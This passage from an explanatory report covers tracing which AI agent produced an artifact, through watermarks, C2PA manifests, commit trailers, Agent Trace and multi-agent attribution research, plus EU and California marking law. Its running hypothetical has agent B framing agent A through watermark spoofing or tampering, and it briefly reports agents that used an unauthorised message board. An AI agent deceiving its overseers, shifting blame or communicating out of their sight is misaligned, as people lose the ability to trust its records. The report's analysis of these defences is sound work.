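Someone may also cause the error deliberately, since an attacker who controls B and can produce A's mark can shift the blame to A. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) raises this problem for watermarks whose payload identifies a customer, because a forger could use one to incriminate that customer. It also mentions the reverse problem, in which someone evades responsibility for a real text by pointing out that forgery is possible. If B can fake A's mark, A's employee can dispute mistakes that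 A really made.

### "Processed by" and "written by"

Even without an attacker, readers can attribute an artifact to the wrong agent by inferring too much from a genuine mark. Anthropic describes a mark as a signal that Claude processed the content, and calls it "not fully conclusive". People often use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise or convert material from other sources, and the result can carry Claude's mark.

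If an employee writes the second half of the report in French, including the wrong figure, and A translates it, the English text will match A's watermark key. The risk of blaming A is much smaller after light editing. If 60% of freely chosen tokens are green, as before, a 1,000-token translation would have an expected score of 6.3, far above the threshold of 3.1. If A only proofread the passage, choosing a tenth of the tokens and copying the rest, the expected score would be 0.6, and the test would almost never flag it. A proofread text would need about 24,000 tokens to reach the threshold. The watermark is therefore clearest when the model translates or fully rewrites a text, even though someone else may have supplied all the facts.

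B could exploit this without forging anything by writing the wrong figure into a passage, asking A to translate or rewrite it, and putting only A's version in the report. A's watermark would be accurate, but the manager would need the text that A received to see where the figure came from.

### Copilot as co-author by default

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can add a commit trailer that names Copilot as co-author when it detects AI-generated code. Until April 2026, it did so only if the user had turned the feature on. Three changes in Microsoft's public repository then altered the default, as Penligent's *VS Code Copilot Co-Author* documents:

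| Date merged | New default | When VS Code adds the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | `all` | For any AI-generated code it detects, including short completions |
| 27 April 2026 | `chatAndAgent` | Only for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode |
| 3 May 2026 | `off` | Only if the user turns the feature on |

According to It's FOSS, a member of the VS Code team merged the first change without a release note or other notice to users. Accepting one suggested line could then result in Copilot being credited as co-author of the whole commit. Some developers reported that the trailer appeared even though they had switched off the editor's AI features, which the 3 May change also prevents.

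Wrongly crediting an AI tool can have consequences at work. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company hadn't approved. A team member replied that there had been no ill intent, that some customers expect such labels, and that many similar tools add them.

Signing the commits wouldn't have helped, because a signed commit can still contain a false trailer. B could add "Co-authored-by: Agent A" to a faulty patch as easily as VS Code added Copilot's name. Before relying on a trailer, the engineer needs to know which program wrote it and what information that program had.

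### Nikon's revoked certificates

A signature made with the right key can still be on the wrong file. In August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera attach signed C2PA manifests to photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack then showed that the camera could put Nikon's signature on images that shouldn't have had it.

In an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon told users that it had confirmed a technical issue on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. Later that month, Nikon announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Nikon located the fault in the function that records provenance, so a forger did not need to steal a key or break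 the cryptography.

After the revocation, other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*, which agrees with PetaPixel that Nikon can't solve the problem by itself. Revoking a certificate protects only readers whose software checks its status.

C2PA validators check whether a certificate was valid at the time of signing, so a fake time-stamped before the revocation might still pass. Nikon could backdate the revocation to the firmware's release, but genuine photographs from the same weeks would then fail too.

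The company's agent platform has the same role as Nikon's camera. Suppose the agents share a folder. B replaces A's chart with a version that contains a wrong number, keeping the same file name, and A later opens the file, changes a colour and saves it. The platform signs the chart with A's session ID, and every check succeeds. The cryptography works, but tracing the error to A wrongly assumes that A made everything in the signed file. If the platform also stores, as an ingredient, the file that A opened, the manager can see that the number was wrong before A edited the chart.

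### Imitated watermarks

*Spoofing* a watermark means producing text that the detector accepts even though the watermarked model didn't write it. A team at ETH Zürich succeeded about 80% of the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024).

More recent results vary enormously. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tried two methods against the green-list watermark in four settings, with 100 texts per method in each:

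| Method | Detector accepted the text | Detector accepted it and an automatic judge found the quality acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| DE-MARK | 98–100% | 47–64% |
| JSV, from the ETH Zürich team | 0–1% | 0% |

The detector accepted none of the ordinary unwatermarked texts. JSV's failure is weak evidence of safety, because the methods had different resources and Li and colleagues describe the test as a small feasibility check. DE-MARK also needs more access than JSV, including information about token probabilities that a provider could withhold. The researchers tested forgery only on the green-list watermark, so these rates don't apply to Claude's or Gemini's watermark.

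The false-alarm rates calculated earlier assume that the writer knows nothing about the key. If B may be imitating A, the manager needs a different number. Suppose A and B are equally likely to have written a passage, and A's text shows A's mark 95% of the time. Let *f* be the chance that B's text shows it too. If the passage has A's mark, the chance that A wrote it is:

```
0.95 / (0.95 + f)
```

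With an ordinary false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, this is 99.9%. If B can imitate the mark half the time, it falls to 66%, and if B nearly always succeeds, the manager can learn almost nothing from the mark. She will rarely know *f*, because it depends on how hard someone has tried to imitate the mark.

One defence is to look for signs of imitation. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* presents a test for traces that forgers leave in a text when they have learned a watermark from examples. Another defence is to make each word choice depend on more of the preceding text, so that the pattern is harder to learn, but edits to the text then weaken the watermark faster.

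### Altered text that keeps its watermark

If B already has A's draft, it can change the figure and leave everything else alone, without having to imitate A's watermark. This is known as *piggyback spoofing*. Suppose A's passage has 500 tokens and B replaces the three that make up the figure. This disturbs four pairs of neighbouring tokens, or seven runs of five, so the expected test score falls by less than 2%. Making a watermark more robust to honest editing also makes it more likely to survive this kind of tampering.

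Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, measured how often a detector's score revealed that a marked text had been altered. They replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens, or had another model reverse the text's sentiment. At a 1% false-alarm rate, four existing watermarks exposed at most 23.1% of the altered texts, and SynthID-Text at most 13%.

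Their own scheme, Cocktail, puts two signals into each word choice. A robust signal depends on the previous token, so it survives most edits. A fragile signal depends on all the preceding text, so a single change disrupts it from that point on. The detector reads the two together:

| Robust signal | Fragile signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Intact |
| Present | Absent | Altered |
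| Absent | Not considered | No watermark |

Cocktail flagged 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts, again with 1% false alarms and no clear loss of quality. If B changed a figure near the start of A's passage, the manager would probably learn that someone had tampered with it, but not who had done so or what the original figure was.

Whether the detector catches a changed figure depends heavily on the figure's position. If B changes a number in the last tenth of the passage, nine-tenths of the fragile signal remains and the text may pass as intact. If someone copies a paragraph from the middle without changing it, the detector would probably still report it as altered, because it lacks the text on which the fragile signal depends.

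### Unforgeable watermarks

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) explains why a low false-alarm rate doesn't prevent framing. Most watermarks guarantee *soundness*, which means that text written independently of the key will almost never trigger the detector. This guarantee covers an honest human author, but not agent B once it has read agent A's watermarked drafts, because those drafts depend on the key.

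*Unforgeability* is a stronger guarantee. The attacker may request as many watermarked texts as they like and test their attempts on the detector. They still can't produce a text that the detector accepts unless it is close to one of the texts they received.

The definition of forgery has to exclude texts close to what A wrote, because otherwise correcting a typo in A's draft would count as forgery. Earlier unforgeable schemes had roughly this problem, and *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) notes that a plain digital signature tolerates no change to the block of text it covers.

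A signature can fail even when nobody has changed the text. Bileve, an earlier scheme, signs the numbers that stand for the model's tokens. Software that later splits the same text into tokens may divide it differently, which changes the numbers. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Bileve's signature failed on 91.1% of unmodified texts.

Lin and colleagues solve the problem by signing a special kind of hash:

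1. The software generates the text in blocks of fixed length.
2. It hashes each block in a way that later lets a checker tell whether another block is nearly the same.
3. It signs the hash and hides both the hash and the signature in the word choices of the next block.
4. The checker recovers the signature from each block and tests it against the block before.

In the public version, anyone can run this check, but only the holder of the private key can add the mark. Aaronson said he didn't know how to build this kind of scheme.

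Unforgeability alone wouldn't protect A. If B changes 1.4 million to 4.1 million, the passage is still close enough to A's original that the checker accepts it as A's. The scheme therefore also provides *recoverability*, which lets the checker reconstruct the original wording from the altered text and the hidden hash, so the manager could see that A had written 1.4 million.

These results are mathematical proofs that cover replaced characters but not insertions or deletions, which would shift all the later blocks. The text must also be long enough to carry the signature. A common type of digital signature has 512 bits. By the earlier formula, a green-list watermark would need at least 1,800 tokens to carry it if 80% of the tokens had the intended colour, and 17,600 if only 60% did. The hash would need more tokens still, so the sales report is probably too short.

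### Could B frame A?

The answer depends as much on how the company sets up a mark as on the type of mark:

| Mark | Could B make A appear responsible for the figure? | What B would need |
|---|---|---|
| Author line or trailer, unsigned | Yes | Permission to make a commit |
| Commit signature, shared key | Yes | A's name in the author line |
| Commit signature, separate keys | Only indirectly | A's key, or a way to get the figure into A's commit |
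| Manifest, agent supplies the name | Yes | To give A's name |
| Manifest, platform supplies the session ID | Only indirectly | A fault in the platform, or a way to make A save the file |
| Provider's text watermark | No, because it is the same for A and B | Nothing would work |
| Text watermark with A's own key or payload | Yes | A passage by A in which to change the number |
| Cocktail with A's own keys | Sometimes | A number near the end of A's passage |
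| Recoverable watermark with A's own key | Only indirectly | A way to make A write the figure |

Signed manifests, signed commits and watermarks do not protect agent A from blame if agent B can persuade it to write or save the wrong figure. The artifact then carries A's genuine mark, and only a record of what A received can show that the error came from B.

Signatures and watermarks differ most in their assumptions about a forger. Under the standard definition, a signature scheme is secure if an attacker who can get A's signatures on any number of chosen documents still can't sign a new one as A. Forging a signature would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody is known to have solved. The company can therefore publish A's signed work without making forgery easier. Its main risks are that someone gets access to the key or tricks A into signing something it shouldn't.

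An ordinary watermark also has a secret key, but the company must assume that nobody has learned enough of the pattern from A's published text to imitate it. Each new text gives an imitator more to study. The detector usually needs the same key that creates the mark, so whoever runs the test on A's behalf could also forge A's watermark. Checking a signature requires only the public key, which can't be used to sign.

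A signature also covers the exact number, while a watermark depends on the words around it. If the company has a signed copy of A's draft with the figure 1.4 million, and the final report gives 4.1 million, A's watermark on the report is no reason to blame A for the wrong figure.

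## One artifact edited by several agents

Even when every mark is genuine, "who made this?" can have several correct answers. Suppose one sentence in the sales report has this history:

1. A misreads 1.4 million in the script's output and drafts "Northern sales were 4.1 million."
2. A sends B the draft, and suggests comparing each region with last year and dropping the paragraph on refunds.
3. B rewrites the sentence as "Sales in the north reached 4.1 million, far above last year's," and deletes the paragraph on refunds.
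4. C proofreads the report and changes "north" to "North".

C is the last editor. B chose most of the words, but A supplied the figure and the idea of comparing it with last year. The decision to drop the refunds left no words in the report. If the manager wants to know where the wrong figure came from, the answer is A. If a shareholder complains that the report hides refunds, the manager has to find out who decided to leave them out, and knowing that B deleted them is only part of the answer.

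### A chain of manifests

If the report is a PDF and the platform signs it whenever an agent finishes, the file ends up with a manifest for each agent's turn:

```
Manifest 3 (active)   C   opened, edited    parent: manifest 2
Manifest 2            B   opened, edited    parent: manifest 1
Manifest 1            A   created           component: chart

input: script's output
```

The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that each new manifest lists the previous version of the file as its parent, and that the file also includes the chart's own manifest. If A and B had written separate halves and someone had joined them, the finished report's manifest would list both halves as components instead.

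The active manifest identifies the last editor, and the chain shows who handled the report before that, but not necessarily who wrote which sentence. To work that out, the manager has to find the drafts and compare them, because the manifests contain a hash of each draft but usually not the draft itself. She can use the hashes to confirm that a file labelled "A's draft" is the one the platform signed for A.

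The platform may also sign less often. C2PA's guidance recommends a manifest only for significant events, such as creating or exporting a file, because signing takes effort and a short chain is easier to validate. If all three agents work in one editor and the platform signs only the export, there is a single manifest. Its list of actions could still give a session ID for each edit, but C2PA advises readers to rely on the recorded times rather than the order of the list. The platform would serve the manager's purpose better by treating every handover between agents as a significant event.

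### When one agent doesn't sign

Suppose B uses a tool that doesn't support C2PA. What the manager loses depends on what that tool does with A's manifest.

If the tool leaves A's manifest in the file, the manifest's hash no longer matches the file after B's rewrite. When C opens the report, C's software can record the failed check along with the ingredient. Google's code for reading and writing manifests has a field for the results of these checks. The manager can then see that something changed A's draft before C received it, but can't tell what changed it.

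If the tool drops the manifest, C's software finds a parent of unknown provenance. The record then omits A as well as B, even though the platform signed A's draft properly. C is the only agent left in the chain, and a careless reader might blame it for the whole report.

A company can repair such a gap if it has kept the earlier manifest. C2PA's guidance gives the example of a broadcaster whose video passes through some older tools. The broadcaster uses a watermark as a soft binding to recover the stored manifest, then adds it to a new manifest as an ingredient. The new manifest also states that the record was interrupted and later restored. The same method would restore A's place in the chart's chain and show that there was a gap, but B would still be missing, and the manager would need other records to find out who had the file in the meantime.

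### Line-by-line blame

Git can give more detail if the company keeps the report as a text file and each agent commits its own changes under its own name. The command `git blame` goes through a file and shows, for each line, the last commit that changed it. Before C's correction, the output might look like this:

```
4c81 (Agent A)  Sales rose in all four regions.
b730 (Agent B)  Sales in the north reached 4.1 million, far above last year's.
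4c81 (Agent A)  The chart below gives the totals.
```

After C capitalises "North", git blame attributes the whole second line to C, who changed one letter, because it shows only the last editor of each line. The attribution can be even less precise if the file stores a whole paragraph as one line, because anyone who corrects a comma is then listed as the editor of the entire paragraph. Putting each sentence on its own line reduces the problem.

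To trace the figure, the engineer can search the history for the text "4.1 million":

```
git log -S"4.1 million" -- report.txt
```

This search lists the commits that changed how many times the text appears in the file. It finds A's commit, which added the figure, but omits B's and C's because they kept it. Searching the same way for a phrase from the refunds paragraph would find B's deletion, which `git blame` can't show because the lines are no longer in the file.

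All of this requires separate commits. After a squash, both commands lead only to the combined commit. The search covers only the repository's history, so if A had copied the wrong figure from a web page, Git would still identify A's commit as the place where it first appeared.

### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording which lines of code came from an AI. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, published it in January. A record for C's patch might include the following:

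```
"path": "sales/totals.py",
"conversations": [{
  "url": "(link to C's conversation)",
  "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
  "ranges": [{ "start_line": 42, "end_line": 45 }]
}]
```

The format groups lines of code by conversation. This comes close to identifying an instance, since an instance is a single thread of context and a conversation is usually the stored form of one. In the specification's example, two models produce code in one conversation, which fits the rule that an agent remains the same instance when its model changes.

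But the link to the conversation is optional, and a record that identifies lines 1 to 50 only as AI-written is still valid. The format has no field for an instance, although a vendor could put an identifier in the free-form metadata. Cursor suggests marking handovers between agents by naming a different contributor for some of the lines, but a contributor is identified only by type (human, AI, mixed or unknown) and model. If A handed over to B within one conversation and both used the same model, their lines would look the same.

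To find out who wrote a line, the reader runs `git blame` to find the last commit that touched it, then looks up the record for that commit. So Agent Trace has the same bias towards the last editor. The lookup can also fail after someone rebases or squashes the commits, because the new commit's hash differs from the one in the record. Cursor leaves this problem to implementers, but notes in its code repository that Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an ID that stays the same after a rebase. Similarly, *agentdiff*, an open-source tool that uses the format, files each record under its own random ID and treats the commit hash as extra information, according to *agentdiff 0.1.25*.

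A record can include a hash of the lines so a program can recognise them after they move. The example in the specification uses MurmurHash3, a fast hash that offers no protection against deliberate forgery. The format also has no field for a signature, so anyone who can edit the records can credit C's lines to A. Tools can add their own protection. For example, *agentdiff 0.1.30* describes signing every record.

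The format has attracted attention but is at an early stage. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by the company behind the coding agent Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, git-ai, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as supporters. Supporters may not have implemented the format, but at least one other project, VT Code, has (*vtcode-exec-events 0.98.7* contains the code). Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's review of new technologies, rated it "Assess" in April, which means worth exploring. In late November, the specification was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0. Its own examples would fail its formal rules, because they give the version number as "0.1.0" and the rules require two parts, such as "1.0".

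### Two watermarks in one text

A watermark is embedded in word choices, so it can preserve some of the attribution that git blame loses. If agent B rewrites a line but repeats a long phrase from agent A's draft, git blame credits the whole line to B. B had little choice in the repeated words, and they still carry A's watermark.

Suppose A and B have separate watermark keys, and the manager tests a 900-token passage. A's words make up 60% of it and B's make up 40%, in two separate blocks. As before, an agent that had written all 900 tokens would have an expected score of 6. But B's tokens look unmarked under A's key, so they dilute A's signal, and A's tokens dilute B's in the same way:

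```
A: 6 × 0.6 = 3.6
B: 6 × 0.4 = 2.4
```

A's expected score is above the one-key threshold of 3.09 and B's is below it. Neither comes near 6.0, the threshold for a million keys. Actual scores vary around these averages, so the outcome is partly luck:

| Text tested | Key | Expected score | Chance of passing 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 tokens | A's | 3.6 | 70% |
| All 900 tokens | B's | 2.4 | 24% |
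| B's 360 tokens only | B's | 3.8 | 76% |

Testing the whole passage will therefore most likely produce a match for A and none for B. The manager might then conclude that A wrote everything, including B's 360 tokens. Testing B's part separately works better, even though it is much shorter, because A's words no longer dilute B's watermark.

But she has to know where B's part begins. Trying ten sections raises the risk of a false match just as trying ten keys would, so she would need a threshold of about 3.7 for each section, which B's 360 tokens would pass only slightly more than half the time. If the text is longer, she could test it whole, but the length she needs varies inversely with the square of the agent's share. If the agent wrote 40% of the text, she needs about 1,500 tokens for an expected score of 3.09, compared with 240 if it wrote all of it.

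C's capital letter is far too small to detect. Even a correction of 12 tokens would have an expected score of only 0.7.

### Finding the boundaries automatically

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, present a method for dividing a text among several agents without any logs. They call it Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), and it works like this:

1. Each agent has its own key. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the key and the previous token to shuffle the vocabulary. It then slightly raises some tokens' scores and lowers others', in a pattern that identifies the agent.
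2. An auditor who holds all the keys later calculates how well each token fits each agent's pattern.
3. The auditor's program averages these results over a window of 64 tokens, which it moves along the text 16 tokens at a time.
4. At each position, it measures how far the best-fitting agent is ahead of the second-best. It marks a boundary where this lead shifts to a new level.
5. It assigns each segment between boundaries to the agent that fits it best.

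The researchers tested groups of four, five and six agents, all using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They arranged each group as a star (a central agent communicates with the others), a chain (each agent passes its work to the next) or a tree. Each of the nine combinations of size and arrangement had 484 examples.

The table gives the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent, and the average overlap between the tokens an agent wrote and the tokens the method assigned to it. Overlap is the stricter measure. If an agent wrote 100 tokens and the method assigned it 100, 90 of them correctly, the overlap is 90 out of 110, or 82%.

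| Method | Tokens assigned correctly | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| IET | 82–87% | 81–84% |
| Green list that depends on the previous token, one key per agent | 79–83% | 65–71% |
| Fixed green list for each agent | 74–84% | 61–73% |
| Similarity to a profile of each agent, no watermark | 73–77% | 58–64% |
| Asking GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek V3.1, no watermark | 19–32% | 11–19% |

IET did best in every combination, and the arrangement of the agents made little difference. But it beat ordinary green lists by only a few percentage points in the share of tokens assigned correctly. Accuracy was 73–77% even without a watermark, which suggests that the agents' passages already differed noticeably in style or content. That might not be true of A and B, which are both writing about the same sales.

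IET still attributed about one token in six to the wrong agent. Many of these errors are probably near the boundaries, because a 64-token window blurs the point where one agent takes over from another. Shortening the window to 16 tokens lowered accuracy in the four-agent chain from 86% to about 81%, since each window contained less evidence. With 256 tokens, accuracy was 77% in one run and 64% in another. If the wrong figure is close to a boundary, the manager shouldn't rely on IET to identify which agent wrote it.

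Nian and colleagues also changed the texts after the agents had written them. For these tests, they gave the program the true boundaries, so it only had to name the agents:

| Change | Relative fall in correctly assigned tokens |
|---|---|
| Cut the last 10% | 0.3% |
| Cut the last 25% | 0.6% |
| Translated into French and back | 2.4% |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 5.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the segments with unmarked text | 5.6% |

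The translation results are surprisingly good for a watermark in individual word choices, perhaps partly because translating back into English recovered much of the original wording. Knowing the segment boundaries must also have helped, since the program could use the evidence from a whole segment at once. Without the boundaries, the losses could be larger.

Adding keys for agents that weren't involved barely reduced accuracy, which fell from 86.3% to 86.0% with four agents and 12 keys. This is encouraging for a company with a dozen agents, but it is weak evidence about a provider with a million sessions. The program as described always picks one of the registered agents, so if an employee had written a paragraph, IET would attribute it to whichever agent fit best. The company could avoid this by also requiring the match to pass an ordinary watermark test.

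The sales report would be harder to trace than these examples. Nian and colleagues treat a text as a series of blocks, each written by one agent, and their material comes from agents taking turns in a conversation. They didn't test a document in which agent B rewrites half of agent A's sentence and agent C corrects a word in the middle. They also assume that every agent cooperates, and leave forged or suppressed marks for others to study.

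### From authorship to cause

Even a correct list of who wrote what may not be enough to identify the cause of a mistake. Nian and colleagues gave a Llama model records of failed tasks and asked it to find the agent responsible, whom people had already identified. They tested three ways of reading the record. With the agents' names in place, the model was right in 35% to 54% of cases. With the names removed, it was right in at most 4%, because the record no longer contained a name to give. When IET supplied the missing names, the figure rose to between 22% and 24%. Restoring the names helped, but the model often blamed the wrong agent even when it had the original record.

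The deleted paragraph on refunds shows why knowing who wrote the text isn't enough. Agent A suggested the deletion and agent B carried it out, but neither decision left any words in the finished report for a watermark to mark. Agent Trace counts a deletion as a contribution, but it records contributions as ranges of lines in the new version, where deleted lines have no numbers. IET can show that B's passage follows A's in the text, but Nian and colleagues stress that this order needn't match how the agents communicated.

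A record of what each agent received would help here too. In C2PA, the platform could list A's message as an input to B's version, as it would a prompt. For code, a contributor to the Cursor forum thread *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail* proposes keeping two linked records. Agent Trace would connect lines of code to conversations, while a separate record of each run would list its inputs, the earlier artifacts it used and the result of any checks.

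METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared an unauthorised message board. METR traced messages to their writers by comparing a copy of the board with about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single run. The agents had chosen their own names on the board, so METR relied on the transcripts, rather than the names, to connect a message to a particular run.

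If the manager has A's message and B's transcript, she can confirm that B read the suggestion before deleting the paragraph. B might have deleted it anyway, for example because the report was too long. To test this, she could rerun B's task several times with the suggestion and several times without. If B drops the refunds in nine runs out of ten with the suggestion and one out of ten without it, A's message probably made the difference. If B drops them equally often, the decision was probably B's own, or came from an instruction shared by both sets of runs.

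## Privacy, law and whether marks should name the instance

The records that would help the manager most, such as session logs and copies of what each agent read, also show what her colleagues asked their agents to do. Suppose the employee who runs A believes the company dropped the paragraph on refunds to mislead shareholders. She has A draw a chart of the refunds and sends it to a journalist, who publishes it. If the chart's manifest contains A's session ID, her employer can download the published chart, look up the session and identify her.

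Someone might still want such identifiers for cases like the scam calls that Chan and colleagues describe. Catching one agent achieves little if the investigator cannot find its user, who will then start another.

WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) expresses the opposing concern most clearly. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, was commenting on draft EU rules for marking AI content. It divides provenance data into *system* data, which covers the tools, models and operations used and their order, and *personal or contextual* data, which is anything that leads back to individuals, original source files or identifying circumstances. WITNESS wants system data to be mandatory, and personal or contextual data to be left out unless whoever has rights over it chooses to include it.

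One reply is that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers personal data. WITNESS answers that people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, so each company would decide for itself. It also expects other countries, including some with nothing like the GDPR, to copy the EU's rules.

A session ID is hard to place in either category. It describes a run of a program, which seems like system data, but if only one employee uses A, it identifies her. The inputs in A's manifest are a harder case, because the manager needs them to trace the error, but they are the kind of source material WITNESS wants to protect.

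The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because WITNESS mainly worries about data that travels with a file. The manager could record the session ID and the inputs in a log instead. The two sides would still have to agree on who keeps the log and who may search it.

### A random identifier that only the log can resolve

The usual compromise is to put a random number in the file and keep the session's name only in a log, which C2PA's manifest identifiers already allow. To protect the employee, the company needs a new number for every artifact. If all her files had the same number, an outsider could group them, and one file with her name on it would identify her as the source of the rest.

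The company could also keep two separate lists, one linking numbers to sessions and the other linking sessions to people. The manager needs only the first list to find out which agent wrote the wrong figure, but the victim of a scam would need both.

The number is safer in a manifest than in a watermark. The employee can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, but a watermark's payload might survive the screenshot, and she may not know it is there. Anthropic avoids this problem by putting no user information in its text watermark.

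However, a random number protects her only from people who don't have the log, and her employer has it. If the AI provider kept the log instead, her employer would have to ask the provider for the name. But then the provider could identify the users behind every customer's files, and so could anyone who hacked the provider or could legally force it to hand over the log. Letting her switch the identifier off would protect her better, but an attacker who controlled B could switch it off too. Software can't reliably tell a whistleblower from a thief, so a person has to judge each request to look up a number.

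The manager can probably consult her own company's log, within the limits of employment and data protection law. A customer who lost money because of the report would normally need the company's consent or a court order to see it. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that an intermediary could release a name when someone has a legal claim, but this does not settle how strong the claim must be or which country's courts may decide.

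A cautious rule would require anyone who wants to trace an artifact to submit it. The log's keeper would check the signature, answer for that file only, and record the request. This would prevent an employer from asking for everything one employee had made. It wouldn't help against a government that could demand the whole log. The best protection against that is to delete old entries, but a company that deleted them after two weeks couldn't answer a manager who asked about a file a month later.

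### What Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires

EU law doesn't require marks to name an instance. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

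The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain that the marking duty focuses on the content's artificial origin, "not on who created the content". Providers shouldn't process information about the creator to mark content, and they don't need to record a file's full history. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

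A provider therefore can't use Article 50(2) to justify putting a user's identity into a mark. A company that wants to trace its agents needs a separate justification under data protection law whenever the trace leads to a person. Using a random number doesn't remove that requirement, because the number is still personal data for an organisation that can link it to someone.

The guidelines also leave out much of what agents produce. Applied to the example, they give roughly these results:

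| Artifact | Does it need a mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chart drawn by A's image model | Yes | It is an AI-generated image that people will see |
| B's rewrite of the report | Yes | It changes the style and structure as well as the grammar |
| C's proofreading | No | It is standard editing |
| A translation of the report | No | The guidelines list translation among minor changes |
| C's patch | No | It is source code, which may include the comments |
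| C's message telling A that the script is ready | No, if only agents read it | It passes from machine to machine |
| The agents' reasoning and web requests | No | They are intermediate steps or actions, not content for people |

The manager would need the messages between agents to find out who first suggested dropping the refunds, but the law doesn't require a mark on those messages. This is understandable, since Article 50(2) is meant to stop AI content from deceiving people, and a message that only an agent reads doesn't deceive anyone.

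The European Commission also exempts some internal business output, but only if it is strictly technical, intended for a limited group of professionals and kept inside the company. A sales report probably isn't technical enough, and it certainly wouldn't qualify once it went to shareholders.

If the company built the agents itself and runs them under its own name, it may count as the provider. It could then rely on marks added by the model's supplier, but would still be responsible for them.

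### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the legal duty into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that signing does not guarantee compliance, because the authorities still assess whether a provider meets the law.

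For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories normally use both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. The Code names no metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), the press-technology body that maintains the source-type list used in C2PA manifests, says only C2PA meets the criteria. Plain text needs only a watermark, which signatories must add to texts longer than 200 tokens. At the 60% green rate used earlier, the test would miss more than half of 200-token texts, and the Code says watermarks may be less reliable at this length.

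The required metadata records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The European Commission encourages signatories to add the names of the system and the company and the time of creation, and allows them to add the model's version. None of this would distinguish A from B. The Code also recommends combining several operations by one system into a single entry, so if A and B ran on the same system, their edits might appear as one entry.

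The final text advises signatories to leave out privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, signatories must comply with data protection law when including it and should preferably put it in a separate field. This is much of what WITNESS wanted for personal data, but the more detailed system data it wanted to make mandatory is still optional.

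Logging is also optional. Signatories that keep logs to recognise their own output may record only the output, must let users control what is stored and for how long, and must delete the record once it has served its purpose. The European Commission adds that this creates no general duty to keep prompts. These limits would help the employee who contacted the journalist. They also mean the manager can't expect a provider's detection log to contain what B read, so her company has to keep that record itself.

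The rule against removing marks could be more useful to her. Signatories must, where technically feasible, preserve recognisable metadata marks on files their systems take as input. If A's draft is a signed PDF and B's tool comes from a signatory, A's mark should survive B's rewrite. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata marks, although open-source providers need only alert users to this as good practice. WITNESS asked for an explicit exception for personal information that someone wants removed. The final Code allows changes for accuracy and for "specific legitimate processing", which may or may not cover such a request.

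Signatories must provide a free way to detect their marks, although smaller providers may charge heavy users. Signatories may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. IPTC reports that they must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can either use a shared standard for sending each query to the right detector or add a readable signpost that shows which detector to use. The manager might then no longer have to try one provider after another, but would still learn only the provider's name.

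### California's unique identifier

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, comes closer to requiring an identifier. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later moved its start date to 2 August 2026. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives, to the extent feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier.

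The disclosure rule doesn't cover text, so it could apply to A's chart but not to B's rewrite or C's patch. The act also doesn't specify what the identifier must identify. A new random number for each image seems to be enough, and the act doesn't require a log linking the number to a session.

The act distinguishes system data from personal data, much as WITNESS proposes. Each provider must offer a free detection tool that shows the system data in a file but not the personal data. Information about a device or service counts as personal data if someone could reasonably associate that information with a particular user. The tool may therefore have to hide an identifier that leads to the employee who runs A.

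### Marks as evidence in court

If a customer sues over the wrong figure, the company might offer B's marks as evidence. In US federal courts, it would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the marks are what it claims they are. The judge or jury would then decide how much weight to give them.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose a way to put numbers on both steps. They give a file three scores between 0 and 1: *m* for its manifest, *w* for its watermark, and *z* for a cryptographic proof that an approved model produced it. For domestic courts, they combine the scores like this:

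```
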